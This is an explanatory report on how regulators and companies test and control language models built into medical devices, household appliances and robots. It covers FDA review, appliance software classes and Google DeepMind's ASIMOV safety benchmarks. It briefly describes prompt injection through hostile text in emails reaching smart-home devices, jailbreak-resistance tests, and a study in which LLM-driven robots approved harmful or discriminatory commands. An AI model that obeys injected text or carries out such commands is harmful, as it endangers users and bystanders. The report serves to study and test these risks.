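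The cumulative rule matters when a model is updated repeatedly. Suppose version A leaves out a needed reminder to check again in 1.0% of messages, version B in 1.4%, version C in 1.8% and version D in 2.2%. Each update raises the rate by only 0.4 percentage points, but version D omits the reminder more than twice as often as version A, the version the FDA reviewed. To notice this, the manufacturer has to keep version A's test results and repeat the same tests on each new version. It also has to know that the model has changed, which it may not if another company runs the model.

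### The cost of filing

According to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*, the fee for a standard 510(k) is $28,653 for the year to September 30, 2027, or $7,163 for a qualifying small business. The standard fee has risen about 10% in a year. A manufacturer that replaced its language model every three months and filed a new 510(k) each time would pay about $115,000 a year in standard fees, plus the cost of preparing the evidence. That would be a serious expense for a small company that did not qualify for the discount, but probably not for a large one.

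The delay is a bigger problem. For 510(k)s submitted in the year to September 2025, the average decision took 141 days, according to the FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026). That included about 76 days with the FDA and 66 with the company, for example while it answered questions. A fifth of decisions took 60 days or less, but another fifth took at least 237. The final average will be slightly higher, because 98 filings were still waiting for a decision in June 2026.

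Reviews may also be getting slower. Analysts at the financial firm BTIG found that clearance took about 156 days on average in the first half of 2026, seven or eight days longer than before, MedTech Dive reports. The FDA says that it and the device industry missed their shared target for total decision time on filings from the 2024 financial year. A draft agreement would lower the target from 128 to 112 days between 2028 and 2032, according to a separate MedTech Dive article. Even 112 days is longer than three months, so a company that filed for every quarterly version would typically receive clearance for one version after the next had come out.

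Waiting can also harm patients. If version B gives dangerous advice less often than version A, users are worse off every month the manufacturer waits to install it. A slow review gives the company a reason to keep an old model, or to decide that a borderline change does not need a filing.

### Approving changes in advance

Congress has given the FDA a way to reduce these delays, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). A manufacturer submits a list of future changes along with its device, and the FDA reviews them together. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can later make those changes without a new filing. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance for devices that use AI, recommends that each plan have three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a law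 firm's summary, describe what goes into them:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes, how often the company expects to make them, whether they happen automatically and whether every user gets the same version.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will develop and test each change, what results the changed device must achieve, how users will learn about the change and when the company will go back to the old version.
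- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol keeps the device safe.

The glucose app's description might allow the manufacturer to install a newer version of the same language model up to four times a year, for the same kinds of message. The protocol might require 3,000 test conversations about falling glucose with no dangerous replies. If the test conversations resembled real ones, passing would give about 95% confidence that the true rate of dangerous replies was below one in 1,000, since 0.999^3000 is about 5%. A carmaker's proven-in-use argument uses the same reasoning.

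That rate might still be too high. If 100,000 people each had one such conversation a week, one dangerous reply in 1,000 would mean 100 dangerous replies a week. The FDA might reasonably ask for a larger test or for more fixed messages. A plan helps because the company and the FDA have this argument before version B exists, when the company does not yet know which standard its new model would pass.

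A plan can cover only changes that keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff explained that plans are optional and should include only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. The company has to follow the plan exactly. If version B produced one dangerous reply in the 3,000 conversations, the company could not install it under the plan and justify the failure afterward. Breaking the plan can make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can go to court to stop sales or seize the product. Changing the plan itself usually requires another filing.

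The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes software that helps primary care doctors assess photographs of skin lesions. The software's change control plan allows the company to add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard, so it can add two new phones without a new submission. Giving the software directly to patients would require a new submission, even if the analysis of the photographs stayed the same, because patients using it on their own face many risks that the plan did not consider. The FDA replaced this guidance in 2025, but Brown and Szewczyk report that the current version includes the same example.

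In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that warns of a sudden decline in intensive care patients and finds that the software can now predict the decline before it begins. The plan did not include prediction, so the company needs a new filing before it can advertise the ability. Until then, it can leave the prediction out of its product. A new language model may also gain abilities that nobody planned, but its users can discover them by asking. The maker of the glucose app would have to search for new abilities and block the risky ones, and a plan written a year earlier might not list which ones to look for.

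The FDA also wants the protocol to cover training data and retraining methods. As with ISO/PAS 8800, this is difficult for a company that rents its language model.

### Does the process catch unsafe changes?

The FDA refuses few of the filings it decides. By the end of June 2026, it had made 3,377 decisions on filings from the year to September 2025 and found 143 devices, or 4.2%, not substantially equivalent, according to its own figures. Companies withdrew another 229 filings, and the FDA deleted 157.

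These figures are weak evidence about unsafe software changes because they combine new devices with changed ones, and software with everything from surgical tools to dental equipment. The FDA can also refuse a filing because the company supplied too little evidence, even if no one found a danger. Review may also prevent harm without a refusal. The average filing went through 1.7 rounds of review, so many companies had to provide more information before they got an answer, and some may have fixed a fault in the process. Others may have dropped a risky change because they knew the FDA would examine it.

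The figures also leave out every change a company decided not to file. If manufacturers often misjudge the threshold, the worst changes could be among those the FDA never sees. A better test would compare recalls after software changes that companies filed with recalls after changes they only documented. It would need to account for the filed changes probably being riskier to begin with.

A 510(k) review can miss a lethal fault, as it did with the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. The FDA's current questions would be more likely to draw attention to the machine's missing interlocks, because they cover any change to a control that protects against serious harm. But the manufacturer, AECL, would still have answered those questions itself.

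### A changed device and a first device

The flowchart applies to adding a language model only if the FDA has already cleared the device, as in the glucose app. US law defines a medical device by its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating a disease, so a general chatbot is not a device just because people ask it about their health. If a company builds the same language model into its first glucose monitor, the monitor is a new device and needs a first submission unless that type of device is exempt. The model's earlier use on a website does not count as a cleared version of the monitor.

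Putting software into hardware does not by itself trigger medical review. The FDA's definition of device software includes programs that perform a medical purpose without being part of a physical device, so the glucose app needs review whether it runs on an ordinary phone or inside a bedside monitor. A talking refrigerator needs no medical review unless its maker sells it for a medical purpose, such as managing diabetes.

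Regulators of other products could use the cumulative comparison too, but they would first need a reviewed version of the product to compare against. When FoloToy changed Kumma, no public body had a record of the original bear's risks and protections. A toymaker in that position can test whether a new model gives better answers than the last one, but nobody outside the company can check how far the toy has changed from an accepted version, because no reviewer has accepted one.

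## A cleared device with a language model, and FDA's 2026 proposals

UpDoc, a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes, is a real counterpart to the hypothetical glucose app. Patients report their blood sugar by talking or typing, and the app tells them how much insulin to take. The FDA cleared it through a 510(k), number K253281, on December 23, 2025, 85 days after receiving the filing. The company, also called UpDoc, announced the clearance on June 25, 2026. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company described the app as the first medical device software with language models that talk to patients.

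### How UpDoc sets a dose

A doctor first enters a treatment plan on a website, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar range and the rule for adjusting the dose. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes the software on UpDoc's servers as a conversation service and a clinical service. The conversation service collects the patient's readings, meals, symptoms and insulin use, and the clinical service calculates the next dose from the doctor's rules. According to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, UpDoc's patent suggests that a language model handles the conversation and a clinical algorithm calculates the dose.

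Suppose a patient on 20 units of insulin reports a morning reading of 160, and the target range is 80 to 130. The clinical service applies the doctor's rule, which might add 2 units. According to the company's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, no single adjustment can exceed 20% by default, or 4 units here. Increases are at least three days apart. If the patient reports a symptom the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

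Like the gate that stops a car assistant from turning off the headlights, this design leaves the dangerous decision to fixed rules. But the gate uses a reliable speed signal, while UpDoc's rules may depend on what the conversation service recorded. If a patient says 115 and the service records 150, the clinical service will correctly apply the rule to the wrong number and may raise a dose that should have stayed the same. Four consecutive 20% increases would double the dose in less than two weeks, unless the doctor's maximum stopped them. A glucose meter that sends its readings directly to the app avoids this problem. The patient still has to report symptoms, though, and if the service fails to record one, the app may not lock when it should.

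### What the FDA reviewed

In its filing, UpDoc compared the app with d-Nav, an older insulin calculator whose users enter their readings on a keypad. The company submitted software and cybersecurity tests, along with usability studies with patients and health professionals. It did no clinical testing. The FDA concluded from the usability studies that people could use the app without making mistakes that might endanger them.

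Neither of the two FDA documents mentions a language model or reports how often the conversation service misunderstood patients, though the company may have supplied such figures in the full filing. It is unclear whether the FDA considers UpDoc a generative AI device, a category that includes devices with language models. In September 2026, months after UpDoc's announcement, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any such devices. Perhaps the FDA regards UpDoc as a dose calculator with an unusual way of entering data, since the company's summary presents voice and chat in those terms. The case therefore reveals little about how the FDA would review a model that gives medical advice of its own, but it suggests that a company can get a device cleared more easily by keeping the model out of the medical decision.

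The FDA also authorised a plan for later changes to UpDoc, such as new types of insulin, new ways to enter data and an interface in Spanish or Mandarin. The dosing logic must remain deterministic, meaning that the same information always produces the same dose. None of the plan's categories covers replacing the language model, so the company would have to decide whether a replacement needed a new 510(k). Adding a language could also matter, because if patients could speak to the app in Mandarin, the conversation service might misunderstand them more often than it does English speakers.

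UpDoc is software, but the same reasoning would apply to an insulin pump with a language model. The clinical service would send the dose to a motor instead of a screen, so the patient would have less chance to notice a strange dose before receiving it. The FDA would also have to review the pump's mechanics, but the questions about misheard readings would be the same.

Putting generative AI into medical hardware does not always lead to a review. Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024, and the company told MedTech Dive that it did not need to file. The feature gives wellness recommendations, while UpDoc gives treatment instructions.

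### The August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. The paper is not guidance or draft guidance, and no company has to follow it. The web page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. Formal policy could take months or years, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and its main guidance followed years later.

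The FDA's usual approach to software relies on testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs. But with generative AI, the range may be too large for this to be practical, according to a passage quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

The paper suggests testing the finished device as patients or doctors would use it, and "not the foundation model standing alone". A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other companies build on. The finished device also includes the system prompt, the filters and any sources the model searches. If the FDA adopted this approach, a device maker could not rely on the model developer's test results alone.

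### Two measures of risk

The amount of evidence would depend on two measures, which the FDA draws as the axes of a grid. One is how independently the device acts. The least independent devices only provide information, such as a patient's risk of heart disease. Devices at the next level direct someone to do something, those above them act under a clinician's supervision, and the most independent act alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

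The most detailed account of the paper is *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared. In the FDA examples it reports, advice to use hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low on the grid. Advice about adjusting insulin, or about whether chest pain needs emergency care, is high even though the device only provides words. A device that independently prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that independently starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

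The FDA would judge what the device does in practice, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. It would also consider how a realistic conversation develops, because a chat that begins with general information may end with advice to change a dose. Devices for patients might rank higher than devices for doctors, because patients are less able to recognise a wrong answer.

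In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), filed on October 19, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, supports the two measures but asks for clear criteria and worked examples, because without them two companies might place similar devices differently. The Chamber also fears that a small difference in placement could greatly change the requirements, so that companies would design around the boundaries instead of the risk. Carmakers face the same problem with the ASIL grades in ISO 26262.

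Another weakness of the grid is that a device's independence only partly stands in for the probability of harm. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to the usual combination of probability and severity, because a device that acts alone leaves fewer chances for a person to catch a mistake. But two devices could act equally independently and make mistakes at very different rates, which only testing can measure. The grid can still determine how much testing each device needs.

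### Ten things to test

The FDA compares its approach to how doctors qualify. No examiner can test a doctor on every possible patient, so doctors take examinations and then practise under supervision. For devices, the examination would be a set of benchmarks, standard tests done outside patient care. The paper lists ten elements, and a device maker would use the ones that suit its product.

| Element | What testers would check |
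|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Does it send people for help in time, without sending everyone to hospital? |
| Staying within its role | Do tricks, emotional pressure or long conversations lead it astray? Does it refuse reasonable requests? |
| Handling uncertainty | Does it sound confident about disputed or outdated information? |
| Clinical knowledge | Does it know current guidelines and which drugs are unsafe together? |
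| Gathering information | Does it ask follow-up questions before settling on an explanation? |
| Calculation | Does it get doses and unit conversions right, and notice implausible values? |
| Communication | Can patients understand it, and does it avoid encouraging too much trust? |
| Consistency | Does the answer change if someone repeats or rewords the question? |
| Performance across groups | Does it work as well for people with different accents or reading levels? |
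| Acting with tools | Does it notice when a tool fails, and wait for a person before doing something irreversible? |

These elements cover several questions that UpDoc's published summaries leave open. Testers could have people with many accents say "one hundred and fifteen" over kitchen noise and count how often the service recorded a different number. Reviewers could also use much of the list for other products. PIRG's long conversations with the Kumma bear in effect tested whether the toy stayed within its role.

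The device maker would have to set the pass mark before the test. The experts or language model scoring the answers should be independent of both the device maker and the model developer. The FDA also recognises that public benchmarks can mislead, for instance because the questions may have been in a model's training data. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Arnold & Porter, reports that the agency is considering whether independent organisations could maintain the test sets and run some of the tests.

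### Five ways to check a device in practice

A device that does well on benchmarks may still fail in a busy clinic. The FDA therefore describes five forms of clinical confirmation, which become more rigorous and generally expose patients to more risk:

1. **Retrospective evaluation** runs the device on records of real patients and compares its answers with what clinicians did or should have done.
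2. **Shadow deployment** runs it alongside real care, but nobody treating the patient sees its output.
3. **Standardised patient interactions** use trained actors who all present the same symptoms in the same way.
4. **Clinician adjudication** has clinicians judge the device's performance on real cases, sometimes without knowing which answers came from the device.
5. **A prospective study** follows patients while the device is in use, sometimes with a randomly chosen comparison group.

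In a shadow deployment of an insulin assistant, a nurse could keep managing the patient's dose while the device records what it would have advised. This would capture real voices and misunderstandings without changing anyone's treatment, but it would not show whether patients follow the advice correctly.

The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study. For questions with no single correct answer, it suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. A panel would usually be harder to match because it can catch mistakes that its individual members would make.

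Lenz calls the FDA's forms of clinical confirmation reasonable, but writes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation essentially describe the verification and validation that device makers already do, and that the new names may confuse people. Lenz's more basic objection is that the paper does not discuss how a company should specify what a generative device must do, even though the pass marks ought to follow from that. The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability, and would prefer tests of specific tasks. This objection is reasonable. If a doctor can treat pneumonia, we can infer a lot about what else that doctor can do, but a model may explain insulin well and still convert a unit wrongly. The ten elements reduce this problem by testing such abilities separately.

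### A confidential file on the model

A device maker that rents a language model may know little about it, and the model developer may not want to share trade secrets with every customer. To address this, the FDA has proposed a voluntary foundation model device master file, which would extend an existing programme for confidential information.

The model developer would send the file directly to the FDA. It could describe the model's design, the sources of its training data, its known failures, its performance on medical benchmarks and across patient groups, its guardrails, and the developer's commitments to announce updates. A device maker would then ask the developer for permission to refer to the file in its own submission. The FDA's reviewers could read the file, but the device maker might never see it. If twenty companies built devices on the same model, the developer would have to submit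 the information only once.

Speaking to MedTech Dive, Morrison Foerster lawyer Brigid Bondoc compared this to a drug's gel capsule, whose manufacturer can give the FDA the recipe without revealing it to the drug company. The comparison is limited because a capsule does much the same thing in every drug, while a language model behaves differently under different system prompts. The FDA would therefore not treat the file as approval of the model for any medical use. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe.

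The file would help the FDA's reviewers more than the device maker's engineers, who are not allowed to read it. Under ISO 26262, a car-part supplier writes down its assumptions so that the carmaker can check them against the vehicle. The device maker could not make the same check. If a tendency to confuse two units of blood sugar were recorded in the file, the FDA might learn of it only after the device maker had designed its product. A public list of known failures and tested conditions, with trade secrets kept in the confidential file, would solve much of this problem.

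Developers may also decline to take part. The FDA acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics suggests a developer could use such a file to attract medical customers. That might persuade a company specialising in health care, but a developer with hundreds of millions of other users could easily decide that medical devices are not worth the effort.

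### When the model developer makes the change

The FDA also asks how device makers should detect changes that the model developer makes to a rented model.

A device maker can partly address this by contract, asking the model's developer to keep a fixed version available, give notice before changing the model and allow audits. A fixed version is the simplest protection because the device maker decides when to switch. But the developer will eventually retire old versions, and a small device maker may have little power to negotiate.

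The device maker can also test for model changes itself. In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether repeating the same performance test every night would be enough to catch unannounced model changes by a supplier. How well this works depends on the size of the test and the kind of error. Suppose the test has 500 conversations, and the current model leaves out an important reminder in 1% of them, or about 5 a night. The company sets an alarm for 10 or more omissions. If each result is independent, chance alone will trigger the alarm on about one night in 30. If an update raises the error rate to 2.2%, the alarm will go off on about two nights in three, so the company will probably notice within a few days.

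Rare errors are much harder to detect. If an update doubled the rate of a deadly mistake from one in 10,000 replies to one in 5,000, the nightly test would still find no such mistake on nine nights out of ten. A nightly test can therefore catch a general decline, but it cannot replace keeping the model version fixed or setting hard limits on what the model can do.

Once a device maker knows about a change, it could repeat the benchmarks from its original review and compare the results. The FDA is considering what to require next, from a record in the company's own files to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Authorisation in advance can work only if the company controls when the new version reaches patients. If the model's developer has already replaced the old version, the company needs a fallback, such as fixed messages that doctors have approved, or it has to switch the feature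 off.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative AI device if the manufacturer monitors it closely after sale. The manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for a gradual decline in performance. Other AI systems might do some of the monitoring, though someone would have to evaluate those systems too.

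Innolitics, which sells services to device makers, strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of the model in one group of people, months before launch, and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Monitoring covers real patients and later versions, and can find failures that nobody predicted. This is a good argument for monitoring but a weaker one for less testing before sale, because monitoring finds a fault only after patients have been exposed to it.

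The glucose app illustrates the potential harm from this trade. If one reply in 1,000 were dangerous, its 100,000 users would receive 100 dangerous replies a week. Clinicians who review 300 random conversations a week would take more than three weeks, on average, to see the first one, and by then the app would have given more than 300. A test of 3,000 realistic conversations before sale would very probably have found one without putting any patient at risk. But if the test conversations did not resemble real ones, the test could have missed the problem entirely, and only monitoring would have found it.

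The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In its comment, the Chamber asks that evidence and monitoring requirements rise gradually with risk, and that the FDA give examples of when evidence from shadow deployment would be reliable enough to support a review. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, also wants oversight based on risk.

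Supporters of monitoring want different things. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are too loose and that companies do not always keep their products working well. Her criticism supports adding monitoring, but it does not justify accepting weaker evidence before sale. Parts of the industry have resisted new monitoring rules. In an earlier consultation that closed in December 2025, the trade group AdvaMed warned that duplicative or prescriptive requirements could undermine safety and innovation, Healthcare Dive reports. If companies won lighter testing before sale and then successfully opposed strict monitoring, patients would have neither strict testing nor strict monitoring to protect them.

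The FDA would also need a way to enforce the monitoring that companies promise in return for clearance. Lenz notes that the FDA's guidance already allows data collected after sale to settle some questions about a device's effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice. The monitoring proposals may also require new legal powers. Without those powers, a company could get its device cleared by promising to monitor it, then monitor it badly.

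The trade seems reasonable for devices whose mistakes are minor and easy to correct, such as one that recommends a cream for poison ivy. It is much harder to defend for insulin, because one wrong dose can kill and shadow deployment can collect realistic evidence first. The FDA is already trying something similar in a pilot programme called TEMPO, which lets companies collect data from real use without premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. If the FDA publishes how many faults the companies find and how long patients were exposed to them, those figures will be better evidence on the trade than the comments can provide.

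## Household appliances and robots

No agency like the FDA clears household appliances before they go on sale, but manufacturers have long had to meet standards on electric shock, fire and dangerous moving parts. Language models can now operate some of these machines. Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home, which are replacing the companies' older voice assistants, can set an oven, turn up the heating, start a robot vacuum cleaner or unlock a door if the owner has connected those devices.

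Older assistants mostly matched set phrases to set functions, while Alexa+ interprets what the user wants. Mehrotra (2026), in *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful*, reports that Amazon has released tools for device makers to connect deeper features of their products. In Amazon's example, described in the German news article *Amazon baut Alexa+ für Smarthome und Buchungen aus* (2026), the owner of a washing machine describes the clothes and Alexa+ picks the programme. A wrong guess there might shrink a jumper, but with an oven it could set the wrong temperature. Amazon also says that people control their homes more often with Alexa+ than with the old Alexa, so they are more exposed to any mistakes. Hostile text hidden in an email or other message can also affect connected devices if the assistant reads it and treats it as an instruction.

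### How appliance standards grade software

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the two main standards. IEC 60335 covers the safety of the whole appliance, and IEC 60730 covers the automatic controls inside it. Annex H of IEC 60730 sorts control software into three classes by how much the appliance's safety depends on it. The definitions below follow *Software Classes*, a guide from the chipmaker Microchip.

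| Class | Role of the software | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody relies on it for safety | A room thermostat or lighting control |
| B | It prevents a hazard when something other than the software fails | Code that keeps a washing machine's door locked while the drum spins |
| C | It prevents a hazard with no other protective device to help | The ignition control of a gas burner |

The class A examples come from Renesas' *IEC/UL 60730 Functional Safety for Home Appliances*. For class C, Microchip's *Background Information* mentions special hazards such as explosions.

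The same program can belong to different software classes in different appliances. IEC (2001), an older edition of IEC 60335, requires software to be class C if its failure alone would cause a hazard. An oven's temperature program would be class C if nothing else could stop the heater from starting a fire. If the oven had an independent cut-out, the program could be class A, because its failure alone would not cause a fire.

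Software in classes B and C has to keep checking its hardware for problems such as memory faults. An oven maker could not run these checks on a language model in Amazon's data centre. Even if it could, passing them would show only that the computer was working, and the model might still have misunderstood the request. In practice, the maker has to put the language model in class A and protect the user some other way. Carmakers do much the same when they leave a model ungraded and put a gate between it and the headlights.

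The 2001 edition also requires the evaluation and relevant tests to be repeated after a software modification, but only if the modification could influence the results of tests on the protective electronic circuits. IEC has since revised the standard, most recently with *Amendment 1* (2025). Certification under Annex H also brings continuing checks by an outside body. Intertek (2026), a testing company, lists firmware version control, production-line tests and follow-up evaluations.

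These checks focus on the appliance. Connecting a certified oven to Alexa+ may leave its protective circuits unchanged, and replacing the model on Amazon's servers does not change the oven's firmware. Under the 2001 rule, neither step would require new tests. Skipping tests is sensible only if the protective circuits can protect against the assistant's mistakes.

### An oven and a front door

A thermal cut-out is a switch in the heater's power supply. In a common design, a small metal disc bends when it gets too hot and breaks the circuit. The cut-out doesn't depend on the oven's software, so no command can override it.

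Suppose an oven has a maximum setting of 250°C and a cut-out that turns off the heater at 320°C. The owner asks for 180°C, but the assistant mistakenly sends 280°C. The oven's own program should reject that setting. If the program also fails and the heater stays on, the cut-out turns it off when the oven reaches 320°C. AECL gave up some protection of this kind when it left interlocks out of the Therac-25.

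Some mistaken commands can cause harm despite the cut-out. If someone has left a plastic tray in the oven and the assistant turns the oven on, the tray can melt or burn at an ordinary baking temperature. IEC 60335 partly addresses this risk. For an appliance that could be dangerous when operated remotely, someone must first enable remote control on the appliance itself, and its own controls take priority over remote ones. Enabling remote control at the oven gives the owner a chance to look inside, but they may not do so.

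Heating safeguards have a similar gap. A boiler's cut-out prevents overheating, but it doesn't protect a frail 85-year-old if the assistant turns off the heating in January. A minimum temperature set in the thermostat would help, and would be as easy to enforce as a rule restricting headlight commands by speed.

A front-door lock is harder to make safe than an oven. Suppose an assistant hears "let him in" on the television and unlocks the door. The command is valid and the lock works as designed. A temperature sensor can detect when an oven is too hot, but the lock has no sensor that can detect whether the person outside should come in. The lock also has no state that is always safe. Turning an oven off is nearly always safe, but an unlocked door can let a burglar in or a toddler out, and a locked one can trap people in a fire. A handle that always works from the inside lets people escape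 a fire but also makes it easier for the toddler to leave.

The owner can require a spoken PIN or a confirmation on a phone. A PIN would prevent speech from a television from unlocking the door, but it would not stop a child who has heard a parent use it. Not connecting the lock to the assistant is more reliable, though some people want to unlock the door by voice, for example to let in a carer while they are in bed.

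The software classes do not capture this difference. The 2001 edition assigns them according to whether a failure could cause a dangerous malfunction, electric shock, fire, or a mechanical or other hazard. It was written for appliances, and burglary is a different kind of harm. A lock's software could get the same class as a lamp's, even though a wrong command to the lock could be far more serious. For a language model, a better test is whether an independent safeguard would stop the harm if the command were wrong. The oven has one against overheating, but a lock usually has none.

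### How Google DeepMind protects robots

Google DeepMind tested its language model again after adapting it to control robots. The company developed the Gemini Robotics models from Gemini and first reported on them in March 2025. An embodied reasoning (ER) model interprets images from the robot's cameras, communicates with people and plans the task. A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns images and instructions into motor movements.

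*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report on a later version, describes several layers of protection. The models follow Gemini's existing policies against hate speech and other harmful content. They also reason about safety before acting and can trigger lower-level systems, such as collision avoidance. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* groups the safeguards into semantic, physical and operational layers. Semantic safety is mostly common sense about consequences, such as knowing not to hand hot coffee to a child. The company compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but together can stop most hazards.

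Safety layers work better together when they fail for different reasons. If three independent layers each missed one hazard in ten, all three would miss only one in 1,000. But in the July 2026 version, the ER model both plans the robot's work and monitors for people who come too close. If it fails to detect a child behind a chair, it may plan a path through the chair and also fail to trigger a stop. An oven's thermal cut-out, by contrast, doesn't share the mistakes of the oven's program. Google DeepMind warns that its feature for detecting people is part of continuing research and not a guaranteed safety-rated system, though the robot's physical layer may still help.

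### The ASIMOV benchmarks

Google DeepMind's main tests of semantic safety are the ASIMOV benchmarks, which began with *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). A robot constitution is a set of written rules given to the model. The researchers found that automatically amending these rules could bring the model's judgments closer to people's.

The first version tested how well models judged the safety of actions in pictures and written scenarios, some based on real injury reports. The score was the share of yes-or-no answers that matched human judgments. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the ER model and the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash did about equally well. The report called its safety evaluations "some initial assurances" that the standards for Google's other models also applied to robots. That modest wording is appropriate because the models only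 had to answer questions in these tests.

ASIMOV-2.0 followed in September 2025, with tests closer to what a robot has to do. It uses text, realistic images and videos based on injury reports and the operating limits of machines. In one part, the model judges how severe an injury might be. In another, it watches a video in which a safe situation becomes dangerous, and is tested on whether it recognises the risk and when it would intervene. In an example on Google DeepMind's website, a child is near an electrical outlet, and the model puts the last moment to intervene at 3.5 seconds. In the remaining part, the model is given limits for a particular robot body, such as how much force it may use, and is tested on whether it respects them.

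Models had the most trouble with the robot's limits. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, reports that no major model kept its violation rate below 30% when it had to combine those limits with physics and images. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all of which newer versions have since replaced. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, the paper that introduced ASIMOV-2.0, reports that training models to reason explicitly about the limits improved the results. It also reports a gap between how models handled text and other inputs, so a text-only test could be misleading about a robot that relies on cameras.

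The same paper expresses hope that closing such gaps will help AI systems meet ISO 13849, a standard for the safety functions of machinery. The standard's performance level d, which is common for industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A violation rate per test question is a different measure, but 30% is clearly too high for a model to serve as the safety function by itself.

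### Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5

The July 2026 release gave the model control of a humanoid's whole body, whereas earlier versions had controlled only the upper body, for tasks at a table. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) also introduced a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. It tests whether the ER model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when unsure. The benchmark is useful because a robot can cause harm by attempting something it cannot do, such as lifting a pan too heavy for its grip.

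In the model card for the new ER model, Google DeepMind (2026) reports large gains in following safety instructions and monitoring for people, and about the same compliance with content policies as Gemini 3.5 Flash. The company also states that the impact assessment for version 1.5 remains relevant. Much of it probably does, since a model's tendency to insult people should not depend on the robot's body. But a walking humanoid can fall on someone, so the assessment needs new evidence on that risk.

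Google DeepMind released the newest version on November 10, 2026, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable VLA model. The company also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open-source test of whether a robot resists unsafe requests disguised as routine tasks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) states that Google reported 99.5% jailbreak resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 82% for the July ER model. If these are shares of attacks resisted, the success rate of attacks fell from about one in six to one in 200. But Google did not identify the 99.5% as a score on ASIMOV-Jailbreak, and it described Argon as a simulation engine that helped it develop the new robotics model. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well a robot running version 2.5 would resist jailbreaks.

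In a trial with Mercedes-Benz, version 2.5 controlled the arms and hands of a humanoid called Apollo 2, which succeeded in 96% of its pick-and-pack operations. That success rate measures usefulness more than safety. Failing one operation in 25 may be tolerable when the robot is packing car parts, but much less so when it is carrying boiling water.

Google chose these tests itself, and no regulator had to approve the results. It also tells prospective users that it hasn't tested the models on every make of robot and that they are responsible for using them safely. *ARC* argues that ASIMOV-Agentic is necessary but not enough, because it tests the model but doesn't certify the complete robot or determine what that robot may do at a particular site. A company that puts the model into a different robot body would have to do that work.

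### Experiments by other researchers

Google's robot models come with tests designed for robots, but an integrator may instead choose a general-purpose model, an increasingly attractive option. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work in which OpenAI's Astra beat leading vision-language-action (VLA) models at handling objects. Outside experiments suggest that ordinary safety training is not enough for use in robots.

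*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), one of the earlier studies, by Hundt and colleagues, tested how language models would direct robots around people. Its tasks included deciding how close to stand to someone, choosing a facial expression and helping in a home. The harmful tasks drew on FBI reports about abuse with technology, such as stalking with tracking tags and spy cameras, and the prompts requested harm either openly or by implication. According to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*, every model showed discrimination, failed critical safety checks and approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The study is good evidence that the problem existed, but the models it tested are now old, so it does not show how often current models would make the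 same mistakes. Approving a command in text also does not mean that a robot could carry it out.

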